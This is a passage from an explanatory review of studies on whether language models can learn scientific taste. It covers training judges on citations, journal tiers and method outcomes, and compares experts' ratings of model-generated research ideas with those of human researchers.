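Other results suggest that the models lack something they need to judge proposals. Hiding the question raised their scores on those 18 pairs only to chance, and looking up related papers didn't correct the optimism about unsound designs. The safety researchers' most common reason for disagreeing was how well a technique would work, and published papers are a poor record of that because they leave out so many failures. Someone who had tried similar techniques might know more, although the researchers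 had tried some of them and still disagreed.

Fine-tuning could help show whether a model that judges proposals poorly lacks the relevant knowledge or has it but doesn't use it. A few thousand labelled examples can't teach a model much about a scientific field, so if they sharply improved its judgment of new proposals, the model probably had most of the knowledge already and needed to learn which parts of it the judges cared about.

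## Does training on publication and citation records teach taste?

Baig and colleagues needed ten researchers to produce 92 usable pairs of proposals. Publication and citation records supply labelled examples with far less effort. Researchers have trained models on citation counts, on the journals that accepted papers and on published results showing which of two methods performed better. The models became much better at predicting the record they learned from. It is less clear whether they learned to recognise good ideas or something easier to detect that correlates with success.

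### Learning from citations

Tong and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning from community feedback. From 2.1 million papers dated through 2024, they paired papers that were in the same subfield and had similar publication dates. They kept a pair only if one paper had at least eight more citations than the other and the gap was at least 30% of the larger count. A paper with 20 citations could be paired with one that had 12, but not one that had 15. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

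They then trained a language model, the judge, to pick the more cited paper from the titles, abstracts and dates. The judge answers each question eight times and writes out its reasoning before each choice. The reward for answer i is

rᵢ = 1 if the judge picked the more cited paper, and 0 otherwise

Training compares each answer with the rest of its group by calculating an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

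Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If six of the eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero, so the judge learns only from pairs that it sometimes gets wrong. A cap on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting from the original model keep the training stable.

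### From a judge to an idea generator

An idea that nobody has published has no citations, so Tong and colleagues used the judge's opinion as the reward for a second model, the idea generator. The generator reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and proposes a group of follow-up ideas. The judge compares every idea with every other, as in a round-robin tournament. In a group of G ideas, the reward for idea i is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

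rᵢ = (number of ideas that idea i beats) / (G − 1)

Suppose the generator proposes four ideas. A beats all the others, B beats C and D, and C beats only D.

| Idea | Wins | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 1.34 |
| B | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| C | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| D | 0 of 3 | 0.00 | −1.34 |

The rewards average 0.5 and have a standard deviation of about 0.37, so A's advantage is 0.5 / 0.37, or 1.34. The real groups had eight ideas each, so each group had 28 comparisons. The reward depends only on how an idea compares with others in its group, so the best of four dull ideas gets the same reward as the best of four brilliant ones. The generator learns to produce ideas that the judge prefers to the generator's usual output, and any quirks in the judge's standard affect what it learns.

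After training on 4,000 papers, the larger of two generators produced ideas that beat those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% of the time on papers from later months. But the winners were picked by a majority vote of three language models, which were instructed to choose the idea that would have more citations, and nobody carried out the ideas.

Tong and colleagues also trained a generator with an untrained judge, and it still won 73.0% and 70.5% of its comparisons. Most of the improvement therefore came from training the generator to score well with a language model, whether or not that model had been trained on citations. Training the judge on citations added 8.5 to 12.5 percentage points. The three evaluators may share biases with the judge that are unrelated to impact. They picked the more cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time, but those papers, unlike the generator's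 output, were not optimized to score well with a model.

### How well does the judge predict citations?

Tong and colleagues limited their main test to clear cases, in which one paper had at least twice as many citations as the other and at least 32 more. Like Pan and colleagues, they counted an answer only if it was right with the papers shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. A consistent but useless rule, such as preferring the title that comes first in the alphabet, would score about 50%. A rise from 25% to 50% can therefore reflect consistency alone. The smallest model scored 5.3% before training and 61.9% afterwards. The first score suggests that it nearly always picked the paper in the same position, so much of the gain probably came from losing that bias.

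The results for Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion adjustable numbers, are more informative because it was already well above 50%.

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Same test, judge trained only on computer science | 1,000 | 69.7% | 76.4% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Review scores at ICLR, a machine learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
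| Online attention (Altmetric score) | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the main test without this training. The trained judge's lead is only 11 pairs, which could be chance. A strong general-purpose model can evidently predict citations almost as well, although its training data may have included information about the success of some of these papers. On 194 pairs of papers from September to December 2025, training raised the judge's score from 69.6% to 81.4%. Prior exposure can't explain that improvement, because the original model was released before those papers came out.

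Tong and colleagues define impact as citations over all future years, but for their test on 2025 papers they counted citations in July 2026, when the papers were only about 7 to 19 months old. The test therefore shows which papers gained citations quickly, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers take much longer.

Some of what the judge learned applies across fields. Training only on computer science raised its score in physics from 64.4% to 70.9%. Training on all fields raised it to 81.2%, though that training set was also nearly ten times as large. The improvement on biology preprints amounts to nine pairs.

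The high score on conference reviews comes from an easy test. Tong and colleagues used only submissions whose review scores were in the top or bottom tenth and whose reviewers were confident and agreed with one another. The two papers being compared typically differed by about six points on a ten-point scale. Reviewers are most consistent about these cases, but a researcher choosing between two promising projects rarely has such a clear difference to go on.

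### Learning from journal tiers

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou used the journal that published each article as the record of its outcome. Like Trehan and Chopra, they distrust citations, and they argue that a journal's decision records what its gatekeepers thought. Experts sorted journals in eight social sciences into four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair and limited. A language model then turned each article into a pitch of 120 to 150 words describing its question, approach and claimed contribution. The pitch was meant to leave out the results, authors and journal. One pitch proposes an experiment on whether employers think less of job applicants who list video gaming on their résumés than of those who list volleyball.

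Gong and colleagues fine-tuned models separately for each field, on between 2,094 and 5,593 pitches labelled with their journal's tier. They tested the models on articles published after June 2025. Guessing would score 25%. The best fine-tuned model scored 55.0% in public administration, the hardest field, and 85.5% in psychology, the easiest. Across the eight fields, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 34.3% and GPT-5.5 averaged 30.9%.

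In management, 48 journal editors and editorial board members and 174 junior researchers judged the same 120 pitches.

| Judge | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Eleven frontier models, average | 31.1% |
| Best frontier model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 38.8% |
| Junior researchers, individual average | 31.7% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Editors, individual average | 36.2% |
| Editors, majority vote | 41.6% |
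| Best fine-tuned model (Qwen3-4B) | 59.2% |

The majority votes leave out ties, which affected 31 pitches for the editors and 17 for the junior researchers. Each pitch had about three editors but 21 junior researchers. When Gong and colleagues drew junior panels as small as the editors' panels, the junior majority vote averaged 36.1%. The editors' lead over these panels is too small to distinguish from chance on so few pitches. Neither career stage nor familiarity with the topic predicted accuracy, so experience again made little measurable difference.

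The gap between 59.2% and 41.6% probably exaggerates how much better the model judges ideas. Naming the right tier depends on where the field sets the cutoffs between tiers, and the model was trained on thousands of examples of this. Frontier models were especially bad at using the scale. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in one tier, and six of the eleven models never used the lowest tier.

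Gong and colleagues also ran a simpler test, in which a model picked the better of two pitches. GPT-5.2, which had named the right tier only 31.0% of the time, was right on 78.7% of pairs. GPT-4.1 scored 76.0% before fine-tuning and 84.3% after it. These models could already rank pitches fairly well, so fine-tuning seems to have taught them mostly where the boundaries between tiers are, and improved their ranking less. The editors never took the paired test. They agreed more about which pitches were better than about exact tiers, so they too might have done considerably better on pairs than on tiers.

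The fine-tuned models' confidence helped identify which of their answers were right. Across the eight fields, their accuracy averaged 94.6% on the tenth of pitches they were most confident about. The lowest figure was 81.7%, in political science. Editors were almost as confident when they were wrong (3.46 out of 5) as when they were right (3.58). Gong and colleagues therefore suggest letting a model sort the clear cases and leaving the rest to people. In management, though, the most confident tenth is only 12 pitches, and the models' confidence differed less between right and wrong answers than in any other field.

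Little of this skill carried over between fields. Models fine-tuned only on management averaged 32% to 38% in the other seven fields, roughly what frontier models scored without fine-tuning. Gong and colleagues regard taste as a community's collective tacit knowledge, and each community may well have its own, which would explain the poor transfer. But the models would also transfer poorly if they had learned which topics appear in which management journals.

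### Predicting which method works

Citations and journal tiers both record what other researchers thought of a paper. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used a more objective outcome in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They gave a model a research goal and two ideas, such as two methods for getting past a chatbot's safety rules, and asked which would perform better on a set of standard tests. They took the correct answers from results in conference papers, and compared only ideas from the same paper because two papers may run their tests differently.

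Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas and tested it on 1,585 more, each including at least one idea from after the model's training cutoff. The model could also look up earlier papers. Fine-tuning raised its score from 51.4% to 77.0%. Coin-flipping would score about 25%, because the model had to give the right answer with each pair shown in both orders. The 51.4% is therefore about twice chance, although Wen and colleagues describe it as no better than guessing. It shows that the model was fairly consistent across the two orders before fine-tuning, though it may have known little about which ideas work.

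For comparison, 25 researchers in language processing judged 45 pairs on topics they knew, with five people judging each pair and spending about nine minutes on each judgment. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the fine-tuned model. Counting only the researcher who turned out to be best on each topic gave 60.0%. The model beat the majority vote by seven pairs, which could be luck, but it was scored under a stricter rule, since the researchers answered each question only once. The researchers' result also fits other evidence that experts are poor at ranking experiments by how well they will turn out.

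Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, on the same 6,000 pairs, and its score rose only from 45.0% to 53.7%. Evidently a model needs knowledge from pretraining as well as the examples. This supports the idea that fine-tuning mostly brings out what a model has already learned from text. The result also makes an obvious giveaway in the pairs less likely, since even a weak model should have learned to use one.

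A small model can learn the task, however. For *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public rankings of language-processing methods. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters scored 77.1%, against 61.1% for GPT-5. But its test ideas came from the same kinds of rankings as its training ideas. On 705 newer pairs from other areas, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, it scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. Those pairs were harder, because Mule and colleagues did not exclude ideas with nearly equal results, but the small model's advantage still disappeared outside the area it trained on.

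### Does it help to write out the reasons?

Gong and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train models to reason in writing before naming a tier. These models scored 40.3% in management, compared with 55.0% to 59.2% for models trained to name the tier directly. GPT-5.5 did no better with long reasoning than without it. Gong and colleagues take these results as a sign that the judgment is tacit, so a model learns it better from examples than by putting it into words. They compare them with earlier findings that people's overall judgments can get worse when they have to explain their reasons.

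The reward calculation may also have contributed. A model earned 1 for the right tier, 0.3 for a neighbouring tier and 0 for any other tier. It also earned 0 if its reasoning pointed to a different tier from its answer. If the four tiers were equally common, a model that always answered "strong" would earn 0.25 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.3 = 0.40 on average. Always answering "exceptional" would earn 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.325, because that tier has only one neighbour. The reward therefore encourages an unsure model to choose a middle tier, while the test gives credit only for exact answers.

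Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on its own reasoning, keeping only examples that reached the right answer. It scored 48.0%, compared with 77.0% for direct training. They suspect that the reasoning was poor even when the answer was right. A model that is right half the time by luck will produce many bad arguments for correct answers.

But reasoning does not always hurt. Tong and colleagues' judge, which reasons in writing, learned well from about 160 times as many examples as the management models had. In Mule and colleagues' study, direct training did better on familiar pairs, by 77.1% to about 71%, but the best reasoning model did better on new pairs built by Wen and colleagues, by 67.5% to 63.4%. By then, that model's explanations had become very thin. It sometimes justified its choice by calling an idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. The reasons it gave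 were probably not what helped it on the new pairs.

A doctoral student could ask a model trained on publication and citation records which of two projects to choose, but the reasons it generates might have little to do with what produced its answer. This is a serious limitation for someone who wants to learn taste.

### Does the topic give away the journal?

The journal tiers could inflate the scores. Many lower-tier journals specialise in one subject, so a model could guess the tier from the topic without judging the idea. In psychology, where fine-tuning worked best, the "limited" tier includes journals on religion and on infancy, and the "fair" tier includes journals on ageing, happiness and the psychology of women. Two of the field's four "exceptional" journals mainly publish reviews of earlier research, which a model could also recognise.

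The results in economics fit this explanation. The best fine-tuned model there was right 97% of the time when it rated a pitch "fair" and 91% of the time when it rated one "limited". Those tiers include journals on health economics, economic history, agriculture and the arts. It was right only 64% of the time when it rated a pitch "exceptional" and 48% when it rated one "strong". The "exceptional" tier consists of five general journals, and many of the same subjects appear in the tier below, so topic would help least in telling these two tiers apart, which is also where an economist would most want help.

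Gong and colleagues reply that if surface cues were enough, models would do well without fine-tuning, since their training data surely covers the prestige of journals. But a model that hasn't been fine-tuned has no basis for rating a pitch about ageing as "fair" unless the prompt says that the tiers stand for particular journals. When Gong and colleagues listed the journals in the prompt, frontier models began matching pitches to them by topic and style. They treated this as a leak and left that version out of the main comparison. Even with the lists, the frontier models did worse than the fine-tuned ones, so topic matching without fine-tuning can't account for the whole result. Fine-tuning could, however, teach a model to match pitches to journals much more precisely. Comparing articles on the same topic from different tiers would show how much of the skill remains when topic is held constant.

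### Prestige, fashion and polish

Critics of training on publication and citation records say that popular work is not always good. A model trained on these records may learn to recognise famous laboratories, fashionable subjects or confident writing, and each possibility needs a separate test.

Prestige is the easiest explanation to rule out, at least as a complete one. None of the models are given authors' names. They might still recognise a laboratory from its style or subject, so Tong and colleagues built 541 pairs in which both papers came from the same computer science professor, in the same subfield and the same quarter of the year. Training improved the judge on these pairs about as much as in the other tests. The co-authors could differ, but the judge had clearly learned more than which professors get cited. Wen and colleagues added the names of famous laboratories, such as OpenAI,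 to the descriptions of losing ideas, but this did not sway their model's predictions.

The influence of fashion is harder to test. Tong and colleagues made another 245 pairs of papers on very similar topics, as measured by a separate language model, and training helped there too. Across these pairs and the same-professor pairs, the two main models gained between 8.3 and 11.8 percentage points. So the judge is not just picking papers on fashionable topics, though it could still be picking those that use fashionable methods within a topic.

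Citations measure popularity, and matching the pairs more closely can't fix that. Training on them also made the judge better at predicting Altmetric scores, which count mentions in places such as social media and the news. Tong and colleagues present this as evidence that its judgment generalises, but a judge that had learned what attracts attention would be just as likely to improve in this way.

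Popularity and value do overlap, though. In one example, the judge correctly ranked a paper on a training algorithm above one on generating training data, on the grounds that algorithms would stay useful for longer in a fast-changing field. An experienced researcher might choose a project for the same reason. Citation records are less helpful when popularity and value diverge, for instance when a field neglects a good problem, because they contain no examples labelled as good but neglected.

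Testing a model trained on older articles gives a rough idea of how much of this judgment lasts. Gong and colleagues trained a model on management articles from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on articles from 2025 onwards. It scored 46.7%, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent articles. The model trained on older articles kept about two-thirds of the advantage over guessing, even though its training set was also smaller. It labelled too many pitches "exceptional", perhaps because leading journals have become more selective.

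Gong and colleagues shortened the management pitches to between 40 and 60 words, removing much of the theory and the claimed contribution. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1's score fell from 55.0% to 49.2%, while the score of a smaller version, GPT-4.1-nano, fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The smaller model had apparently relied on details of wording or format, though shortening a pitch also removes some of the idea.

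Wen and colleagues searched for shortcuts more broadly. They used a language model to list hundreds of ways in which the ideas their own model chose might differ from the rest, such as using more advanced mathematics. Across the 289 differences they could test, their model's accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where the shortcut gave the right answer and 68.5% on pairs where it gave the wrong one. A model that used only the shortcut would have scored zero on the second group. These differences therefore seem to affect the model's choices somewhat, but it usually picks the better idea even when the shortcut favours the worse one. Wen and colleagues say they still cannot rule out some reliance on misleading features.

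### Judging with hindsight

Tong and colleagues trained their judge on the abstracts of finished papers, which normally report the main findings, so some of its success may come from recognising impressive results. Scoring the generator's ideas was a different task, because those ideas had no results. The student's three possible projects have no results yet either.

Gong and colleagues removed the results from their pitches, but traces remain. In one pitch, about people who work hard for their family's sake, the stated contribution is "revealing the 'dark side' of family motivation", so a reader can guess what the study found. The original researchers also framed their questions after seeing the data, and a model that summarises an article faithfully will repeat that framing. Every pitch came from a finished study that a journal accepted, so even the "limited" tier contains no abandoned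 projects.

Training a judge with hindsight is acceptable as long as the judge can't use that hindsight when making a decision. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* describes one way to do this. A judge model assesses proposals using only what was known at the time. A teacher model with access to later outcomes identifies why the judge went wrong and revises the judge's written guidelines. For example, if a proposal seemed novel only because it made unsupported claims, the teacher can add a guideline that requires evidence of novelty. A screening step then rejects any guideline that reveals later outcomes.

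That study also found a limit to what any shared record can teach. Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each compared 15 pairs of proposals, and some preferred opposite proposals from the same pair. A judge trained only on citations would give the researchers who disagreed the same answer. It could estimate what their field is likely to reward, but not which project suits each researcher's own aims.

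Wen and colleagues ran a small test of their fine-tuned model on ideas that publication had not filtered. They took 35 ideas for new ways of prompting language models, about half from researchers and the rest from an AI system. Other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with an existing method, dropped the ties and asked the model which had worked better. It was right on 21 of 33 pairs, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

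## How do experts rate research ideas that models propose?

A model that judges proposals badly might still come up with good ones. Tong and colleagues' idea generator improved a great deal with training, but only other models scored its output. Other groups have had researchers rate models' ideas, compare them with published work or, in one study, spend months carrying them out.

### More novel on paper

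In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran the first large comparison between a model's ideas and those of experts. They recruited 104 researchers in language processing, of whom 49 wrote one idea each and 79 reviewed ideas (24 did both). Every idea was a new way of prompting a language model, on one of seven topics such as reducing bias or solving mathematics problems. Such projects need little computing, so other researchers could carry them out later.

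The competing ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time. For each topic, it looked up papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas and ranked the distinct ones by comparing them in pairs. Reviewers saw 49 of the ideas the model had ranked highest and 49 that Si had picked from its output. A language model rewrote all the ideas, including the experts', in the same style so that reviewers could not easily tell who had written them.

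| Average score out of 10 | Experts' ideas | Model's ideas, its own choice | Model's ideas, Si's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The model's ideas scored higher than the experts' on novelty whether Si and colleagues counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. Their leads on excitement, expected effectiveness and the overall score were smaller and less certain, and they scored slightly lower on feasibility. The ideas Si picked from the model's output scored higher overall than the model's own picks, and only 17 ideas were on both lists, which suggests that the model had written some better ideas than the ones it ranked highest.

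Of the 49 experts who wrote ideas, 37 came up with theirs during the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on. The study therefore compared the model's top-ranked ideas from thousands of attempts with fairly ordinary expert ideas. The model's attempts were also repetitive, with only about 200 distinct ideas in every 4,000.

Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their ratings of excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but barely with feasibility (0.10). Reviewers often disagreed with each other. When one half of the reviewers sorted ideas into the best and worst quarters, the other half agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

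### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the model's ideas and 19 of the experts'. Each researcher named some preferred topics, then received a random idea on one of those topics without knowing whether it came from the model or an expert. They had three months and could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Each wrote a short paper. 58 reviewers then wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

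| Average score out of 10 | Experts' ideas: before | Experts' ideas: after | Model's ideas: before | Model's ideas: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on all four measures. The model's ideas ended up slightly behind on each one, but with only 43 projects, those final differences could be due to chance. The study shows that the model's early lead disappeared, but it doesn't establish that the model's ideas were worse.

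Luck in the first round of reviews may explain part of the fall. The model ideas that researchers carried out had started about half a point above the model's usual score for expected effectiveness, and the expert ideas about a quarter of a point below the experts' usual score. If these differences came only from generous or harsh reviewers, a second round of reviews would have shifted the comparison by about 0.75 points anyway, compared with the actual shift of 1.83 points.

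Most of the rest probably comes from the information reviewers had. Before the experiments, many scored an idea as if it would work. One wrote that a project would deserve publication at any conference, "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". After the experiments, reviewers could judge the results. A reviewer of a model's idea for making chatbots more empathetic complained that it barely improved on a simple prompt asking for empathy. Reviewers also began to point out missing comparisons with earlier methods and heavy computing requirements, which they had hardly mentioned before.

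Impractical plans caused a smaller part of the fall. The model often proposed recruiting experts or native speakers to rate large numbers of outputs, which reviewers had found exciting. The researchers who carried out the ideas replaced these studies with cheaper automatic scoring, and reviewers then criticised the papers for it. This happened to six of the model's ideas and none of the experts'. Removing all six left the main result unchanged, but experience would produce this kind of difference, since people who have organised such studies know how expensive they are.

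The reviewers' first scores also predicted their later ones only weakly, and among the model's ideas, those first rated more exciting tended to be rated less exciting later. This may be because reviewers have learned to treat a detailed, confident proposal as a sign that its author has thought hard about whether the idea will work, but a language model can write such a proposal without that thought.

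### Scientists rate hypotheses about their own work

Prompting is a narrow subject, and both studies tested a single model. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader study, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, using 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. For each preprint, a model extracted the scientific puzzle and its background, and a filter discarded the whole extract if any sentence was too close to the preprint's own hypotheses. Then 26 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, proposed their own hypotheses.

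Bao and colleagues sent each author five of these hypotheses. The authors rated each one for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how willing they would be to adopt it. In total, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings. Few people could know the puzzles better, but they already knew how their own studies had turned out.

Models without extended reasoning tended to propose similar hypotheses for the same paper, even when the models came from different companies. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, proposed a wider range. A group that asks five non-reasoning models for ideas may therefore get about the same range of ideas as it would from one.

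All 26 models, including two systems built to search the web, proposed fewer null hypotheses than human authors, who propose few themselves. A null hypothesis predicts no effect or relationship, for example that a drug will not improve survival. Bao and colleagues attribute the shortage to the literature, which contains few null results for models to learn from because failures often go unpublished. The later training that makes models helpful may also encourage positive, interesting-sounding answers, and the survey can't separate the two causes.

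Scientists were more willing to adopt hypotheses that resembled their own. They rated such hypotheses as less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true, and their preference remained after accounting for those ratings. The scientists had usually tested their own hypotheses, so they had evidence for similar ones, though some of the preference may be vanity.

These scientists gave a hypothesis's probability of being true about two and a half times as much weight as its novelty or feasibility, whereas the reviewers of prompting ideas had favoured novelty and excitement. Besides working in a different field, the reviewers were grading other people's proposals, while the scientists were asked what they would take on themselves. People may be more cautious with their own time.

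Medical researchers were the most willing to adopt the models' hypotheses and social scientists the least. The gap came mainly from senior social scientists. Among junior researchers, Bao and colleagues found no significant differences between fields. Across fields, senior scientists rated the hypotheses no worse than junior researchers did, but were less willing to adopt them. The social science hypotheses got lower ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability, perhaps because models have less consensus to learn from in fields with competing interpretations.

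### A small model trained on the ratings

Bao and colleagues then trained a reward model on these ratings, starting from Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. It gives each hypothesis a score s for novelty, and separate scores for feasibility and probability. The scores are meant to predict which of two hypotheses a scientist would rate higher:

P(A rated above B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

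If A scores 0.8 more than B, the predicted chance that a scientist prefers A is 69%. Training adjusts the scores to make the scientists' preferences more probable, and pushes the scores further apart where a scientist's ratings differed more.

The table shows how often each judge agreed with a scientist about which of two hypotheses was better.

| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
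| Leading general reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, scoring each hypothesis separately | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, comparing the two directly | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Trained model, biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained model, social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |

The small trained model beat all the others, including some much larger ones. But its largest margins were over judges that scored each hypothesis separately. These judges gave nearly everything a similar middling score, which made it hard to pick a winner. OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research did much better when it compared the two hypotheses directly, and the trained model then led it by only about three to eight percentage points. Bao and colleagues point out that these direct comparisons were unstable, because rewording the question could change the answer.

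They also report that pairs of conference reviewers agree 61% of the time, and their model exceeds that rate. But those reviewers were judging finished papers, so the figure is weak evidence of how well one scientist could predict another's view of a hypothesis.

The model learned part of the scientists' taste from a written record, which supports the view that taste can be learned without running experiments. But this record was not in the literature. Thousands of scientists had to produce it, and it contains only which hypotheses they liked, with no information about whether those hypotheses were true.

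### Comparing proposals with what the field did next

For *IdeaTaste*, the November 2026 test, Zhong and colleagues had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals in four areas of computer science, using only papers published by the end of 2025. They then compared the proposals with 11,566 papers released in those areas between January and August 2026. The test's main scores come from this comparison and need no ratings.

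The first comparison measures how much the citations in proposals and papers overlap. Suppose a 2026 paper cites four earlier works, A, B, C and D, and a proposal cites C, D and E. They share two of the five works, so their overlap is 2/5, or 0.4. Let x be the average overlap between each proposal and its closest paper, and y the average overlap between each paper and its closest proposal. The final score is 2xy / (x + y). If all the proposals resembled the same few papers and most papers had no close proposal, x might be 0.4 and y only 0.1, giving a score of 0.16. A model therefore can't score well by proposing ideas in only one part of the field.

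The second comparison is of ideas. A model summarises each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. For each heading, another model decides whether a 2026 paper agrees with any of the five proposals closest to it. Rarer agreements count for more, because each heading has a weight of −log₂ p, where p is the share of 2026 papers that agree with another 2026 paper on that heading.

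In machine learning systems, for instance, 28% of papers share a problem with another paper, but only 4% share an approach. The weights come to 1.82 for problem, 1.23 for motivation, 4.65 for approach and 3.79 for research plan. The type of contribution has almost no weight because most papers share it. A paper whose problem and motivation appear among the proposals, but not its approach or plan, therefore scores

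(1.82 + 1.23) / (1.82 + 1.23 + 4.65 + 3.79) ≈ 0.27

Zhong and colleagues define the human level by scoring the 2026 papers against one another. On average, the models reached about 26% of that level on citations and 18% on ideas. The human level on ideas is only 11% to 14%, because researchers in the same field mostly do different things. In absolute terms, the proposals matched about 2% of the papers' weighted content.

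The human level is a harsh standard because a researcher publishing in July 2026 could read work from January and use models released in the spring, while the proposals had to rely on the literature of 2025. Nobody asked researchers to write proposals under the same restriction, so it isn't clear how well they would do. Zhong and colleagues also let two models write as many proposals as there were papers, up to 17 times the usual number, but both still fell far short of the human level.

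### Are the models weaker on approaches than on problems?

The proposals matched human papers on the problem far more often than on the approach. The same is true when human papers are compared with one another, because an approach is more specific than a problem. The next table allows for this, using the two models for which Zhong and colleagues give the details. Its last two columns show each model's matches as a share of the figure for human papers, averaged over the four areas.

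| Part of the idea | 2026 papers that match another | Llama 4 Scout, share of human level | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, share of human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 24% | 26% | 9% |
| Motivation | 36% | 32% | 8% |
| Approach | 5% | 33% | 5% |
| Research plan | 5% | 23% | 1% |

Most of Llama 4 Scout's apparent weakness on approaches disappears. DeepSeek-V4-Flash does fall further behind on approaches and especially on research plans, but it also matches few human problems.

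Another analysis supports the idea that models cover the same tasks and methods as researchers in a field but combine them differently. Zhong and colleagues labelled each document in one area with its task and its method. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash received assigned topics and could read earlier proposals, it covered nearly all the tasks and methods that researchers used, but only about half of their combinations.

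### Is resembling later human work a sign of taste?

A proposal can differ from a paper's approach without being worse. Some language models consist of many specialised parts, and loading the right part from slower memory takes time. A 2026 paper tackled this by retraining the component that chooses the parts so that it would reuse recent ones. One proposal was to predict which parts the model would need and load them in advance. It counts as a miss on approach, although nobody has shown that it would work less well.

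A close match to later papers can even be a bad sign. If a doctoral student proposes something that ten other groups will publish within the year, she has predicted her field's direction well but probably chosen a poor project. Zhong and colleagues accept that the degree of match neither proves nor disproves a proposal's quality, so they also asked eleven experienced reviewers to assess 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers. The reviewers did not know which were which.

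| Average score out of 100 | 2026 papers | All proposals | DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 50 | 39 | 51 |
| Contribution | 54 | 45 | 64 |
| Presentation | 63 | 58 | 75 |
| Feasibility | 75 | 64 | 67 |
| Expected success | 71 | 50 | 62 |
| Overall | 49 | 39 | 47 |

The proposals trailed most on expected success, where the gap was 26 points instead of 15 for proposals that matched no human paper. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are mostly weaker ideas, not opportunities that researchers overlooked.

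But the comparison favours the papers, because their authors had already carried out the ideas and chosen to release the results, while nobody had filtered out the proposals that would fail. Reviewers also labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, against 39% of the papers, so any prejudice against AI would have lowered the proposals' scores. In the overall rating, matched and unmatched proposals both scored 11 points below the papers.

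Differences between the models are stronger evidence that resemblance to human ideas is not a good measure of taste. Llama 4 Scout matched more human ideas than any other model, but reviewers gave its ideas the lowest overall rating, 23 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer, and its rating came close to that of the published papers. Llama's proposals may have been vaguer, which would make them easier to match.

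### Better designs, but not better questions

Hall and Myers (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about where models are weak when they tested them in political science. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, they compared models with Jim Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics who had supervised Hall's doctorate. For the test, which they call SnyderBench, they gave 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste. Each model then tried 15 times to propose a study of cause and effect in American politics, which produced more than 260 usable proposals.

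AI graders and doctoral candidates in American politics saw each proposal next to a condensed version of one of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly and which study would teach us more about something important, assuming nobody knew the answer yet.

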